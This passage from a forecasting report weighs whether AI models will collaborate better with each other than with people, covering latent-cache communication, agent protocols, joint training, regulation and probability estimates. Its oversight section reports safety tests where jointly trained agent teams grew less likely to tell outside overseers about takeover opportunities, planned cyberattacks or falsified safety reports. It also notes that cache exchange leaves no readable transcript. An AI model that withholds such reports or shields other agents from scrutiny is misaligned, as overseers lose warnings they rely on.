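The measured gains were much smaller. Zou and colleagues tested models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) on nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and programming. LatentMAS beat teams that communicated in text by an average of 2.8% when the agents worked in sequence and 4.6% when specialists reported to a summariser. It was also about four times as fast and used 71% to 84% fewer tokens.

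A single model was often even faster. With Qwen3-14B on school mathematics problems, one model scored 83.7% in 536 seconds, the text team 93.8% in 3,729 seconds, and the LatentMAS team 95.2% in 1,952 seconds. An equal-budget comparison, like those by Tran and Kiela, would also give the single model the extra time the teams used.

The accuracy gains may not come from shared thoughts either. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) tested LatentMAS by giving the receiver the cache from a different question. On school mathematics with Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 93.68% with either the right or the wrong cache. On medical questions, accuracy fell by 14.7 points with an empty cache, but by only 0.4 points with a cache from the wrong question. The receiver seems to have needed a normal-looking cache, but little question-specific information from it.

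The result was very different when only the sender had the necessary facts. Cheng and colleagues showed the sender four invented pairs of words and asked the receiver which word went with which. Qwen3-8B answered every question correctly with the right cache, but only 23% to 25% correctly with a cache that lacked the answer. So a cache can carry facts accurately between copies, which is most useful when the partners know different things, as they do in most real collaboration. A cache can also carry mistakes, and when it contained the wrong pairs, about 64% of the receiver's answers followed it.

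### Exchanging caches between different models

Only the model that produced a cache can use it directly, so different models need some form of translation. Fu and colleagues' Cache-to-Cache method trains a small network for each pair of models. Both models read the same question, and the network blends the sender's cache into the receiver's. Blending took 90 milliseconds, while the sender took 1.3 seconds to write its message.

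Fu and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, but the receiver in the main experiments had only 0.6 billion. Accuracy was about 3 to 5 points higher than with text messages, and answers came 2.5 times as fast on average. Simple averages across the four main tests, with a 0.5-billion-parameter sender, show where the gain came from.

| Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
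| Receiver with a text message from the other model | 42.6% |
| Receiver alone, after extra training | 41.5% |
| Cache-to-Cache with a copy of the receiver | 46.4% |
| Cache-to-Cache with the other model | 48.0% |

Training alone accounts for about 4.6 points of the 11-point gain over the untrained receiver, and blending in the cache of a copy of the receiver accounts for another 4.9. Only the last 1.5 points came from using a different model as the partner. The text method received no training, so its 5-point deficit is weak evidence about text as a medium. Cheng and colleagues gave private facts to the sender in a released version of Cache-to-Cache and detected no transfer to the receiver. They tested only one configuration, and a version trained to transfer such facts might do better.

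Yun and colleagues developed a method called HeteroFold for translating between models from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. These models can split the same text into different tokens. Qwen3 treats "unbelievable" as one token, while Ministral-3 splits it into "unbel", "iev" and "able", so HeteroFold first matches tokens by where they end in the text. It then matches layers by depth and converts the numbers in each layer with formulas fitted on 1,600 prompts, without changing either model. When the researchers paired tokens by their order instead, the score on one reading test fell from 50.3 to 0.7.

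Even with good matching, translation can lose a lot. The scores below are out of 100. In the text condition, the receiver read the original material.

| Sender | Receiver | Test | Text | Translated cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-14B | Combining facts from several documents | 64.6 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | School mathematics | 85.7 | 55.1 |
| Ministral-3-14B | Qwen3-4B | School mathematics | 90.1 | 89.2 |
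| Ministral-3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Science questions | 82.8 | 90.4 |

The losses were smaller when the largest model was the sender. In the last row, the receiver did better than when it read the questions itself, perhaps because it inherited some of the larger model's understanding. With texts of 32,768 tokens, passing a translated cache to Ministral-3-14B was also 10.7 times as fast as having it read the text, not counting the time the sender spent reading.

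Translated caches hardly helped teams of different developers' models on HiddenBench, where agents had to share private facts. The teams averaged 30.6% with caches and 29.2% with text. Copies of the same model gained more on the same tasks in a different set-up. In *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026), agents running on Qwen3-4B solved 33.8% of the tasks by sharing caches and 23.1% by sharing text, a difference of 7 tasks out of 65. Sharing caches required an average transfer of 279 megabytes, while the text would fit in a few kilobytes.

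Much of the work still assumes identical models. *Agent Primitives* (2026) restricts cache exchange to agents that run the same model so that the numbers keep their meaning, and *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) also uses four copies of one model. According to *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026), deployed multi-agent systems still coordinate only in natural language. Companies may also face pressure to keep using natural language, because exchanging caches leaves no transcript that a person can read.

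### Shared protocols and memory

Agents from different companies need a common way to find each other and send requests. Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) for this in 2025. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) describes how A2A lets agents discover one another, negotiate permissions, exchange structured messages and manage long-running tasks. Each agent publishes an Agent Card that lists its skills and where to reach it. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) explains that IBM's Agent Communication Protocol labels messages by type, such as "propose", "accept", "reject" or "counter".

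In the image-library job, an Agent Card could show that an agent can edit the code, and the task message could include the request and the files. If the agents disagreed about who should change the saving function, each could recognise the other's message as a counter-proposal. But the format would not specify whether the backup should contain the image before or after the user's edits.

*From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) describes a deliberate trade-off in how agents establish shared meaning. Older standards defined meanings in formal logic, while A2A and the Model Context Protocol let the model interpret descriptions. This makes the newer protocols easier to adopt, but nobody can verify that two agents interpret a description the same way. *From Glue-Code to Protocols* (2025) also describes achieving consistent interpretation as a major obstacle that remains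 after agents from different vendors can connect.

Protocols also can't make agents keep their promises, and broken promises were the problem in about a third of the failed runs that Khatua and colleagues examined. An "accept" label would have recorded the promise without checking the code. Software that runs a test before marking a task as complete would be more useful, and it would work equally well for a human programmer's promise.

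Shared memory can help when partners forget or never hear what others know. In Kotalwar and colleagues' simulated archaeology team, a written record of who knew what improved the answers only slightly by itself, and the full gain also required approvals. Models have an advantage because they can reread a long record in seconds, while a person has to rely on a summary or a search. But a false claim in the record can mislead every member at once if nobody checks it.

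### Preference for model-written text

In the experiments on AI-AI bias, models chose product descriptions written by GPT-4 over human ones much more often than people did. If models give more weight to text that sounds like a model, they may also give more weight to what model partners write. The forecast depends partly on whether this applies only to a model's own writing. Żatuchin compared how often five older models preferred the model-written version when they had written it themselves and when another model had.

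| Material | Written by the same model | Written by another model |
|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | 78.8% | 77.5% |
| Paper abstracts | 60.5% | 61.5% |
| Film summaries | 67.4% | 62.0% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, so any advantage from this preference for AI writing extends to rival developers' models. The preference seems to be a bias in at least some cases, not just a response to better writing. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated human and AI stories about equally on 9 of 11 qualities, while a model judge strongly favoured the AI stories. However, *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found no significant change in a model's judgements of how relevant documents were to a search after another model rewrote the documents. The bias may be weaker when the model is answering a more factual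 question.

None of these studies tested teams, but a simple calculation shows what the bias could do in one. Suppose a model would be right with probability *r* alone, its partner is right with probability *p*, and it accepts the partner's answer with probability *a*, whether or not that answer is correct. Then

team accuracy = *r* + *a*(*p* − *r*)

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and its partner 90%. If the model accepts 90% of a model partner's answers but only 60% of an equally able person's, the model-only team is right 88% of the time and the mixed team 82%. The bias would then produce a real 6-point lead for the model-only team, which would support the partner reading because the partners are equally able. But if both partners were right only 50% of the time, the same acceptance rates would give the model-only team 52% and the mixed team 58%.

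So the preference helps only when the model partner warrants the extra trust. It doesn't help the receiver tell good answers from bad ones, and it may make this harder. Żatuchin discusses an experiment by Tan and colleagues in which models favoured passages they had written themselves. Those passages also repeat the model's existing beliefs, so the models may have been responding to agreement instead of style. A model that trusts a partner because they agree will be especially vulnerable to the errors they share.

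People may be able to overcome much of this disadvantage by having a model rewrite their messages, as long as the rewrite preserves their meaning. A lead that depends on this bias could therefore disappear well before 2035.

### Copies, rivals and people

| Advantage | With a copy | With a rival developer's model | With a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast reading and writing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Taking over a partner's context | Yes, even without rereading it | Yes, by rereading it | Slowly |
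| Direct exchange of internal states | Yes, in small models | Yes, but often less accurate | No |
| Protocols and shared records | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a suitable interface |
| Preference for model-written text | Yes | About as strong | Perhaps, if a model rewrites the message |
| Independent second opinion | Weakest | Somewhat stronger | Probably strongest |

Of these, only the direct exchange of internal states gives models a fundamentally different way to communicate. Its benefit is clearest for copies that hold different facts. Rival models face a commercial obstacle as well as a technical one, because translation methods need access to both models' internal calculations, which companies that sell their models as a service usually keep private. By 2035, one company's models may therefore be able to share caches while rivals still send each other text. In that case, the method would do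 little to make either sample resolution statement true, since the output statement requires a lead with rival models as well as copies, and the partner statement uses only rival models.

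## What models will be trained and permitted to do

Models can exchange messages far faster than people, but they gain little from this unless training teaches them what to send and how to use what they receive. Most training so far has prepared models to answer people. Developers have recently begun to train models in teams as well, and the kind of partner developers favour over the next decade could decide whether models work better with each other or with people. Laws and company rules will also affect how much practice and freedom model-only teams get.

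### How current training prepares models for people

A language model learns human conventions in the first stage of training, by predicting the next token in an enormous amount of text. Developers then usually train it on examples of good answers and ask people which of two answers they prefer. A second model learns to predict those choices, and its predictions become the reward in reinforcement learning, so the language model learns to write more of what people would choose.

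Training a model on people's comparisons of its answers prepares it to explain things to a reader more than to work with a colleague. Someone comparing two answers can reward a clear explanation, but usually can't tell whether the model would keep a promise an hour later. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin et al., 2026) points out that the later stages of training mostly teach models to follow instructions and finish tasks, and don't measure how much each message contributed to a team's decision. According to *Humans' ALMANAC* (2026), agents that work with people often act as assistants responding to instructions and don't actively infer what their partners intend.

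Models have had even less preparation for working with each other. *Large Language Models over Networks* (2026) notes that they learn from text, without taking part in real exchanges between several parties. They therefore have room to improve at working with both people and other models. Results on the Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark suggest that deliberate effort can make a large difference. The leading models did well on tests of unsafe shortcuts and misconduct, which Wu and colleagues attribute to developers' focus on safety, but passed only 45% of the tests in which an upset teammate withdrew.

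### Training models together

In joint reinforcement learning, several models attempt a task together and receive a reward for the shared result. The main difficulty is deciding which model deserves credit. Suppose one model sends the fact that solves the task and another sends ten pointless status reports. A shared reward makes all eleven messages more likely. The pointless ones should appear about as often in failures as in successes, so the reward's effect on them averages out, but only over a great many attempts.

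Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, accepted this problem and trained on many attempts at once. One copy of their model acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight other copies as specialists. The copies share files and a message board, and each can read the others' full working records. A deadline gives them a reason to work in parallel. Everything any member writes gets the same credit, based on the team's total reward.

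The table compares the trained model working alone with the model working in a team of up to nine agents. The "longer" column shows a single agent that had to write as much as the team before submitting an answer. In the last column, eight agents worked separately and another copy picked one of their answers.

| Type of task | One agent | Team | One agent, working longer | Best of eight, as picked by a copy |
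|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| Research reports | 50.5% | 57.4% | 56.0% | 50.4% |
| Command-line tasks | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| Hard programming tasks | 27.5% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% |

The team beat a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks and averaged 3.6 points higher across all 16. Much of this gain came from extra computing, since a single agent that worked longer closed about four-fifths of the gap on the benchmarks where the team won. The team's clearer advantage was speed. Zarov and colleagues calculate that it took about a third as long as the longer-working agent.

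Joint training may have made the difference between gaining and losing from teamwork. Nemotron 3 Super started from the same base model but did not have this training. In the same software, its teams did worse than one agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, by 2.7 points on average. Zarov and colleagues caution that the software may have been unfamiliar to Nemotron. They also lacked the computing power to train a comparison model that worked alone on the same tasks, so the effect of practising in a team remains uncertain.

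Some habits the copies learned would be useful with any partner, human or model. The share of teams in which one member reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67% during training, and specialists increasingly planned or offered to help each other. Other habits depend on having a model as a partner. In software projects with a lead engineer, the specialists read the lead's working record 15 times as often as another specialist's. The lead spent only 6.5% of its actions on coordination and left the others to follow what it was doing. A human lead leaves no such record, and a human specialist couldn't read one fast enough to keep up. This kind of training could therefore widen the gap between how well models work with each other and how well they work with people, even while it teaches good teamwork.

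Chen and colleagues tried to solve the credit problem by rewarding useful messages directly. Their training game has a table of four options rated on five attributes, and each agent sees only some of the ratings. The team has to find the option with the highest total. After each message, a program calculates how likely every agent should think the correct option is, given what that agent knows. It then computes the team's *surprisal*:

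−Σ log₂ P(correct option | what agent *i* knows)

The sum covers all the agents, and a lower value means they have better grounds for choosing correctly. If a message raises the probability from ¼ to ½ for two listeners, surprisal falls by one bit for each, so the sender earns two bits before adjustments. The sender earns nothing for repeating a known fact and is penalized for inventing one. An agent that asks for a missing rating earns credit for what a truthful answer would be worth.

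Three small models trained this way with copies of themselves, then attempted seven new kinds of collaborative task. Their scores rose by an average of 4.6, 3.5 and 4.0 points per task, compared with 1.6, 0.2 and 0.4 when training rewarded only the team's final result. The agents shared more of their private facts and ignored their teammates less often, in 22.8% of conversations instead of 26.3%, but repeated themselves as much as before.

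These gains carried over to new tasks, which matters for a forecast about a broad range of work. It is less clear whether they carry over to new partners, because the teams in both training experiments were made up of copies of one model. Zarov and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Park and colleagues in which models trained together collaborated better than models trained separately. *Large Language Models over Networks* notes that training models together assumes a fixed team, while agents that meet in practice often differ and have different owners.

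### Whether training for one partner helps with another

A simple model shows what would follow if Khatua and colleagues were only partly right that working with people and working with agents rest on the same abilities, an idea they proposed but did not test. Let *c* be the loss that comes from poor general teamwork, such as forgetting to share a fact. Let *h* be the extra loss that arises only with people and *m* the extra loss that arises only with models. Then

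loss with a person − loss with a model = (*c* + *h*) − (*c* + *m*) = *h* − *m*

Better general teamwork reduces a model's losses equally with both kinds of partner, so it doesn't change the gap between them. If *c* is 10 points, *h* is 8 and *m* is 5, a model loses 18 points with a person and 15 with another model. Halving *c* reduces the losses to 13 and 10, but the gap is still 3. If joint training also cuts *m* to 1, the gap grows to 7, which is above the 5-point margin in the sample resolution statements. The answer under the partner reading therefore depends on how much of the improvement is specific to one kind of partner.

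Some evidence suggests that the same abilities help models work with people and with other models. In Overcooked, Ahmad and colleagues' newer method helped about as much with people as with unfamiliar agents. The skills that Chen and colleagues rewarded, such as asking for a missing fact, should also help a person. But teamwork doesn't seem to be a single ability, even when the partners are all models. Wu and colleagues found that models that did better on the other aspects of teamwork tended to do worse at handling conflict.

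Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran the best direct test of transfer to people in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user each copy practised with. One was an ordinary language model told to play a person, and another had learned to imitate the messages that real people send to chatbots. Other models scored the conversations from 0 to 100.

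| Partner in the test | Before training | Trained with the role-playing model | Trained with the imitator of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Imitator of people | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| A second imitator, used only for testing | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

Then 283 people each worked on a piece of writing with two of the assistants and chose the better reply at every turn. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance, and the one trained with the imitator 58.1% of the time. So training with the role-playing model produced a gain of 20 points with a model partner but no detectable benefit for people.

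The table also suggests that training for people transfers to models better than the reverse. The assistant trained with the imitator did as well with the role-playing model as the assistant trained with that model. People are less predictable partners, so an assistant that can work with them may also be able to work with a predictable, cooperative model. Fictitious Co-Play found a similar benefit from training with varied partners in Overcooked. If this holds generally, training for people would improve both kinds of team, while training only for models would mostly improve model-only teams.

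The experiment didn't test two colleagues sharing a job, because every partner in the table was a model acting as a user and the trained model always acted as an assistant. On a benchmark built from real requests, the choice of training partner made no significant difference to results in mathematics or coding, where the assistant's own skill probably mattered most. A lack of transfer may therefore matter more in writing and design than in programming.

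### What developers have reason to train for

Companies that sell chatbots and coding assistants have a reason to train models to work well with people, because people decide whether to keep paying. But a customer who hands over a whole job and returns for the result cares little about how well the model talks with them while it works. As more customers delegate whole jobs, developers gain more from training models to work with each other.

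Developers have already begun to build for such customers. According to Zarov and colleagues, the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi system could divide a job among up to 100 agents in one version and 300 in the next. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's developer changed the team's reward to include a bonus for collaboration and a penalty for delay. Anthropic has tested teams of up to 100 agents on 24-hour tasks and found that larger teams scored higher, though each added agent helped less.

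The growth of such teams doesn't guarantee that agents will collaborate better, because developers can sell the teams for work that needs little collaboration. OpenAI recommends extra agents for jobs that split into independent parts and advises against them when the agents must often change the same material. Anthropic warns that costs rise with every agent and that the benefits diminish beyond a handful. Kimi's developers trained only the agent that assigns the work and left the others unchanged. Such training can make a system very good at delegating without teaching the other agents to settle disagreements with each other.

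Models are much cheaper training partners than people. Zarov and colleagues trained for 200 steps with at least 200 attempts in each, for a total of at least 40,000. Paying a person $20 to spend an hour on each attempt would have cost at least $800,000. Leading developers use several orders of magnitude more computing for reinforcement learning. With a thousand times as many attempts, the wages would be at least $800 million, and training would also have to wait for people to read and reply.

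Simulated people give developers a cheaper way to train models to work with real people, but only if the simulation is good. Suh and colleagues found that simulating people with a larger role-playing model did not produce a significantly better assistant, while using a larger model trained to imitate people did. A company with many users already has the conversations needed to train such an imitator, subject to privacy rules, so this kind of training could remain affordable.

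However, a model that imitates people well in one activity may do so poorly in another. Suh and colleagues built their imitator with a method based on an earlier model called UserLM. When Zhou and colleagues had UserLM play customers, it resembled real customers less closely than most general-purpose models did, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Models also rate conversations more generously than people do. GPT-5.1 rated how human the agent seemed higher than the people who had talked to it did, by 55% of the rating scale. A developer who uses simulated people as both partners and raters could therefore see steady progress that real users would not notice.

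Models from rival companies present a different problem, because their owners may not want the same thing. A travel company and a hotel both benefit when their agents complete a booking, but each wants a better price. The travel company therefore has good reason to train its agent to bargain hard and distrust unverified claims. That training could make the agent worse at working with unfamiliar partners, even when they share a goal.

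The teams that Zarov and colleagues trained show that a shared reward doesn't produce general trust. In one test, eight agents chose between hunting a hare, which guaranteed 4 tokens, and hunting a stag, which paid more but only if at least six agents chose it. The share choosing the stag fell from 98% early in training to 56% at the end. The agents worried more about what the others would do, but they didn't describe themselves as selfish more often. Once this caution had spread, it made sense, because if each of the other seven agents independently chooses the stag 56% of the time, the chance that at least five do is only about one in three.

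Enforcement also helped in a test where agents could contribute to a common fund. When agents could punish those who held back, they kept contributing 94% to 97% of what they had. Without punishment, contributions reached 81% partway through training but ended at about half. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found that some models failed to help even when helping was free and their instructions told them to cooperate, but that tiny incentives increased helping among models that understood the task. Contracts and penalties could therefore make rival agents more reliable by 2035 without any new abilities. Since people respond to contracts too, this is more likely to improve the output of model-only teams than to widen the gap between how well models work with each other and how well they work with people.

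### How oversight could affect the gap

Some laws require people to stay in charge. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law. Unless the dates move again, both sets of duties will apply throughout 2030 to 2035.

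These duties don't necessarily create mixed teams, because someone who watches a system and can stop it may satisfy the law without taking part in the work. Much ordinary programming, design and report writing also falls outside the high-risk categories. The law may lead companies to build better controls for people to use, which would help mixed teams somewhat. It could also encourage a formal approval step that mostly adds delay, especially if reviewers have too much to read.

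Developers have imposed their own limits after the incidents of 2026. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic (2026) said it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In September, the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI was pausing other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. These measures applied to agents in general, so they limited models' work with people as well as their work with each other. Rules aimed at messages between agents would have a much larger effect on how the two kinds of collaboration compare.

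The safety tests by Zarov and colleagues give developers a reason to consider such rules. The researchers placed groups of agents in invented situations and repeated each one 30 times at ten stages of training. The agents almost always refused to do harm, and none took control from the human committee in charge. But as training progressed, they became less likely to tell anyone outside the group about a problem.

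| Situation | Early in training | Later | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chance to take control from people: groups that reported a concern to the inspector | 100% | At most 7% | At most 7% |
| Other agents planning a cyberattack: groups that reported it | 77% | 0% to 3% | 0% |
| A falsified safety report: agents that told the regulator | 68% | 36% to 38% | 53% |

The training didn't reward reporting to outsiders, which may explain the decline, but Zarov and colleagues haven't tested this. They plan to try rewarding such reports. If that works, developers could train teams that collaborate well and still alert people. If it doesn't, developers may insist on a human member or keep teams small, and model-only teams would get less practice at the work where they might outperform teams that include people.

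Oversight also gives companies a reason to keep agents' messages readable. Investigators could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack because the agents had written to each other in text. Zarov and colleagues could see from the agents' reasoning in the cyberattack test that they usually considered raising the alarm and then didn't. A rule requiring text would prevent agents from exchanging internal states directly, but they would still read and write much faster than people, so the rule would probably reduce their advantage only a little.

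### What a restriction hides and what it prevents

A bank might forbid its agents to exchange messages with agents from other companies. A workplace survey would then find people and models working together. That would reflect what the bank permits, and the same models might still collaborate better with each other in a laboratory. A company may also use model-only teams because they are cheap, even though mixed teams would produce better work. Forecasters should therefore be careful with figures on how companies use AI, which could understate or overstate how well models collaborate with each other.

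The sample resolution statements avoid most of this problem because they rely on experiments with publicly available models, which a workplace ban would not affect. But a developer might keep its best team of models for internal use or switch off messages between agents in the public version, and the claim would then count as false even though the ability existed.

If developers instead stop training models together because they fear collusion, the models may never learn to collaborate well, and tests in 2035 would then find no hidden ability. Such a halt would be hard to maintain everywhere, because other groups could continue the work even if the largest companies stopped. Zarov and colleagues started from an openly available base model, used far less computing power than the leading developers, and plan to release their model, software and training tasks.

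## How to put a probability on it

Nobody has compared model-only and mixed teams across the full range of work the claim covers, so any probability for the early 2030s is partly guesswork. Earlier forecasts help a little, because some of their deadlines have passed and we can check how accurate they were. A forecaster can then split the claim into steps, estimate the probability of each step from the evidence, and combine those probabilities.

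### Forecasts on record

The clearest forecast about models working together is in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, where Ngo gave better than even odds of "clear examples of emergent cooperation" by the end of 2025. He meant that AIs given a complex task in a shared environment, such as writing a 1,000-line function, would cooperate without any multi-agent training. He thought most of the predictions on his list were about two years away, but allowed 2.75 years because other people might judge them by different standards.

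Read literally, the prediction probably came true. In *Robot teamups*, Richter (2025) reported on University at Buffalo research in which language model agents learned to cooperate without being told to. The CooperBench results come closer to Ngo's example, because a few pairs of agents agreed, unprompted, on how to divide a programming job and then completed it. Khatua and colleagues published these results in January 2026, but the models were available before the deadline. However, developers reveal little about how they train their models, so outsiders can't rule out some multi-agent practice.

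Cooperation was much less reliable when the agents' interests conflicted. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues had agents share a limited resource, and most models kept cooperation going less than 54% of the time. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that recent models mostly defected, putting their own payoff first. These results don't refute Ngo's prediction, since two agents writing one function have the same goal. Larger examples of cooperation followed in 2026, including the swarm of mathematics agents that Import AI described.

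A commenter on Ngo's post tried to write prediction markets for his list, but there seems to be no published result for a market on cooperation, and Ngo doesn't seem to have graded the item himself. Markets on two of his other predictions, both on the play-money betting site Manifold, show how vague wording can spoil a forecast. *Neural nets will out-perform researchers on peer review by end of 2025* stood at 73% in August 2025, and its creator planned to settle it by asking Ngo. One trader argued that a reviewer's value lies in catching the few papers with serious flaws. A bomb detector that always reports "no bomb" is almost always right, but useless. The creator wanted to compare typical reviews instead. *Neural Nets will generate at least 1 scientific breakthrough or novel theorem* stood at 38% in April 2025. One trader regretted a bet on it after noticing that its wording left unclear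 how important the breakthrough had to be.

As with the bomb detector, comparing teams by success rate treats a small bug and a deleted customer database as equal failures. Model-only teams could therefore succeed more often than teams with people and still do more damage.

No one seems to have published a forecast of the exact claim that models will collaborate better with each other than with people. The closest prediction market, Manifold's *Will a multi-agent AI system publicly outperform a solo frontier model*, was on whether a team of agents would beat the best single model on any recognised benchmark before July 2026. It stood at 89% in June, with only three traders. One of them pointed to a Microsoft system of more than 100 agents that scored 88.45% on a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 83.1% for Claude Mythos alone. The market required only one win on one benchmark, with no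 limit on computing, and neither side included people, so the 89% is weak evidence about teams that combine models and people.

In *enterthewoods's Shortform*, the forum user enterthewoods gave an 80% chance of fully automated coding "teams" by the end of 2026, but was unsure whether ten Claude agents could do more or less than ten times as much as one. Teams could become fully automated without collaborating well if each member is good enough to make up for the losses from poor collaboration.

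### What scenario writers expect

Writers who imagine the next decade in detail often expect a great deal from groups of models. In 2023 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt described a hypothetical GPT-2030 whose developer could run a huge number of copies, which would pool what they learned because they shared parameters. In a 2025 essay on fully automated firms, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that people underrate the collective advantages of AI workers, such as a company's ability to copy its best worker as often as it likes and merge what the copies learn. In *AI 2027*, a scenario from the same year, hundreds of thousands of copies of one model do AI research during 2027.

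The three writers argue mainly from how software works. Developers can copy a model, and small models have already exchanged internal states. But none of the writers had results from an experiment that compared a group of such models with a mixed team of models and people. Their arguments also apply much more to copies of one model than to models from rival companies. Running many copies helps a company produce more, which supports the output reading, but it doesn't show that a copy is a better partner than an equally able person.

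Some of the timetables have already proved too fast. *AI Superorganisms* (2025) predicted that companies would start arranging models into cooperative structures between April and July 2025, with material results by May. Its simple example was an AI manager guiding twenty AI employees, which it expected to bring huge gains. Companies did build teams of agents, but in CooperBench, pairs of that year's models still did worse than one agent doing the whole job.

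*AI 2027* has done better on ordinary measures of progress. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with $18 billion in the scenario. The length of coding task that models could complete 80% of the time grew at 1.04 times the pace in one version of the forecast, but at 0.66 times the pace in the original graph, which contained an error. Neither measure shows how well the scenario's teams of AI copies would work together.

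Forecasters who make striking predictions also tend to expect too much. The forum user jessicata graded eleven predictions about AI in 2025 and found that eight overestimated progress and one underestimated it. As jessicata points out, people who expect impressive AI are more likely to make notable predictions about the near future, so the sample doesn't show that forecasters in general are too optimistic. But it is a reason to discount dramatic scenarios somewhat.

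### The estimate in steps

Three things have to happen before anyone can show that the partner reading is true. Researchers have to publish a suitable test, model-only teams have to lead by the stated margin, and the lead has to survive an adjustment for the partners' ability. The output reading needs only the test and the lead. With placeholder values of 0.8, 0.85 and 0.5,

P(output reading shown) = 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68

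P(partner reading shown) = 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.34

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The 0.85, for example, is the chance of a lead given that someone has run the test. Forecasters who forget this may count the same doubt twice.

The resolution statements require a demanding test, and money is probably the main obstacle to running it. If each person takes part in four sessions and the results of those sessions have a correlation of 0.2, confirming a 10-point lead takes 1,856 mixed sessions with 464 people, rather than the 1,160 sessions needed if all sessions were independent. At $60 an hour, 20 hours of practice and four one-hour sessions cost $1,440 per person, or about $670,000 for all 464. Two research groups would together spend about $1.3 million on wages, five-sixths of it for practice. AI companies and governments could easily afford this,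 but few university departments could.

Researchers already run smaller comparisons, and interest in the subject is growing, so it seems reasonable to put the probability that they will run tests meeting the main requirements at 0.4 to 0.8. The probability that two groups will follow every detail of the statements in the same half-year is lower unless someone pays them to do it.

Several findings suggest that model-only teams will outperform mixed teams of people and models. Models beat mixed teams at page layout and describing tangrams, and in most pairings in Zhou and colleagues' customer-service experiment. The 2024 meta-analysis also suggests that as models improve, mixed teams will more often do worse than their models alone.

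Progress could also make the lead smaller. Suppose a model working alone completes 97% of the test's tasks. A sensible person would leave nearly everything to it, so the mixed team would also score about 97%. Even a perfect model-only team could then lead by only 3 points, less than the margin. Experimenters could choose harder tasks, but they have to publish their task lists before the first session and might misjudge how hard to make them. Mixed teams could also keep an advantage in work that benefits from different ways of thinking, as they did in the word search.

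The rule will miss some true leads. If the true lead is 10 points and each study has an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds the margin, both will show it only 64% of the time. The output statement's conditions on partners and kinds of work lower the chance further. A true lead of 20 points would pass much more easily. These considerations suggest a range of 0.5 to 0.8, below the placeholder of 0.85.

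The chance that a lead survives the adjustment is probably between 0.2 and 0.5. The tangram game gives the best reason to expect such a lead, and joint training could widen the gap between model and human partners. But the partner statement requires rival models, which the tangram game didn't include. It also requires an equal number of turns, which removes most of the benefit of speed. Agents in Overcooked did almost as well with people as with unfamiliar agents, and in the basket game the result depended on the model's role.

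| Step or result | Placeholder | Range | Working value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers publish a suitable test | 0.80 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.60 |
| Model-only teams lead by the margin | 0.85 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.65 |
| The lead survives the adjustment for ability | 0.50 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Output reading shown to be true | 0.68 | 0.20 to 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Partner reading shown to be true | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.32 | 0.14 |

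The ranges and working values are judgements, and another forecaster could choose different ones from the same evidence. The ends of the ranges in the last two rows are less likely than they may appear, because they require every step to be at its lowest value or every step to be at its highest.

The result, 0.39, is the probability that someone will have shown by the deadline that the output reading is true. A bet under the resolution statements is void if nobody runs the tests, so the probability of winning a bet that isn't void is calculated without the first step. For the output reading, that probability is 0.65.

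The partner reading needs another correction. Multiplying the steps treats it as impossible unless model-only teams also produce better results, but a model can lose more to coordination with people even when mixed teams win. This could happen if people bring so much useful knowledge that the team succeeds despite its poor communication. If the chance of this is 0.1 when model-only teams have no lead, then

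P(partner reading) = 0.65 × 0.35 + 0.35 × 0.10 ≈ 0.26

If suitable tests exist, the output reading therefore has about a 65% chance of being true at the end of 2035, and the partner reading about a 26% chance. The partner figure could reasonably be from 13% to 43% if we use the ends of the ranges above and replace the 0.1 with 0.05 or 0.15.

### How the answer changes with the date, the partner and the work

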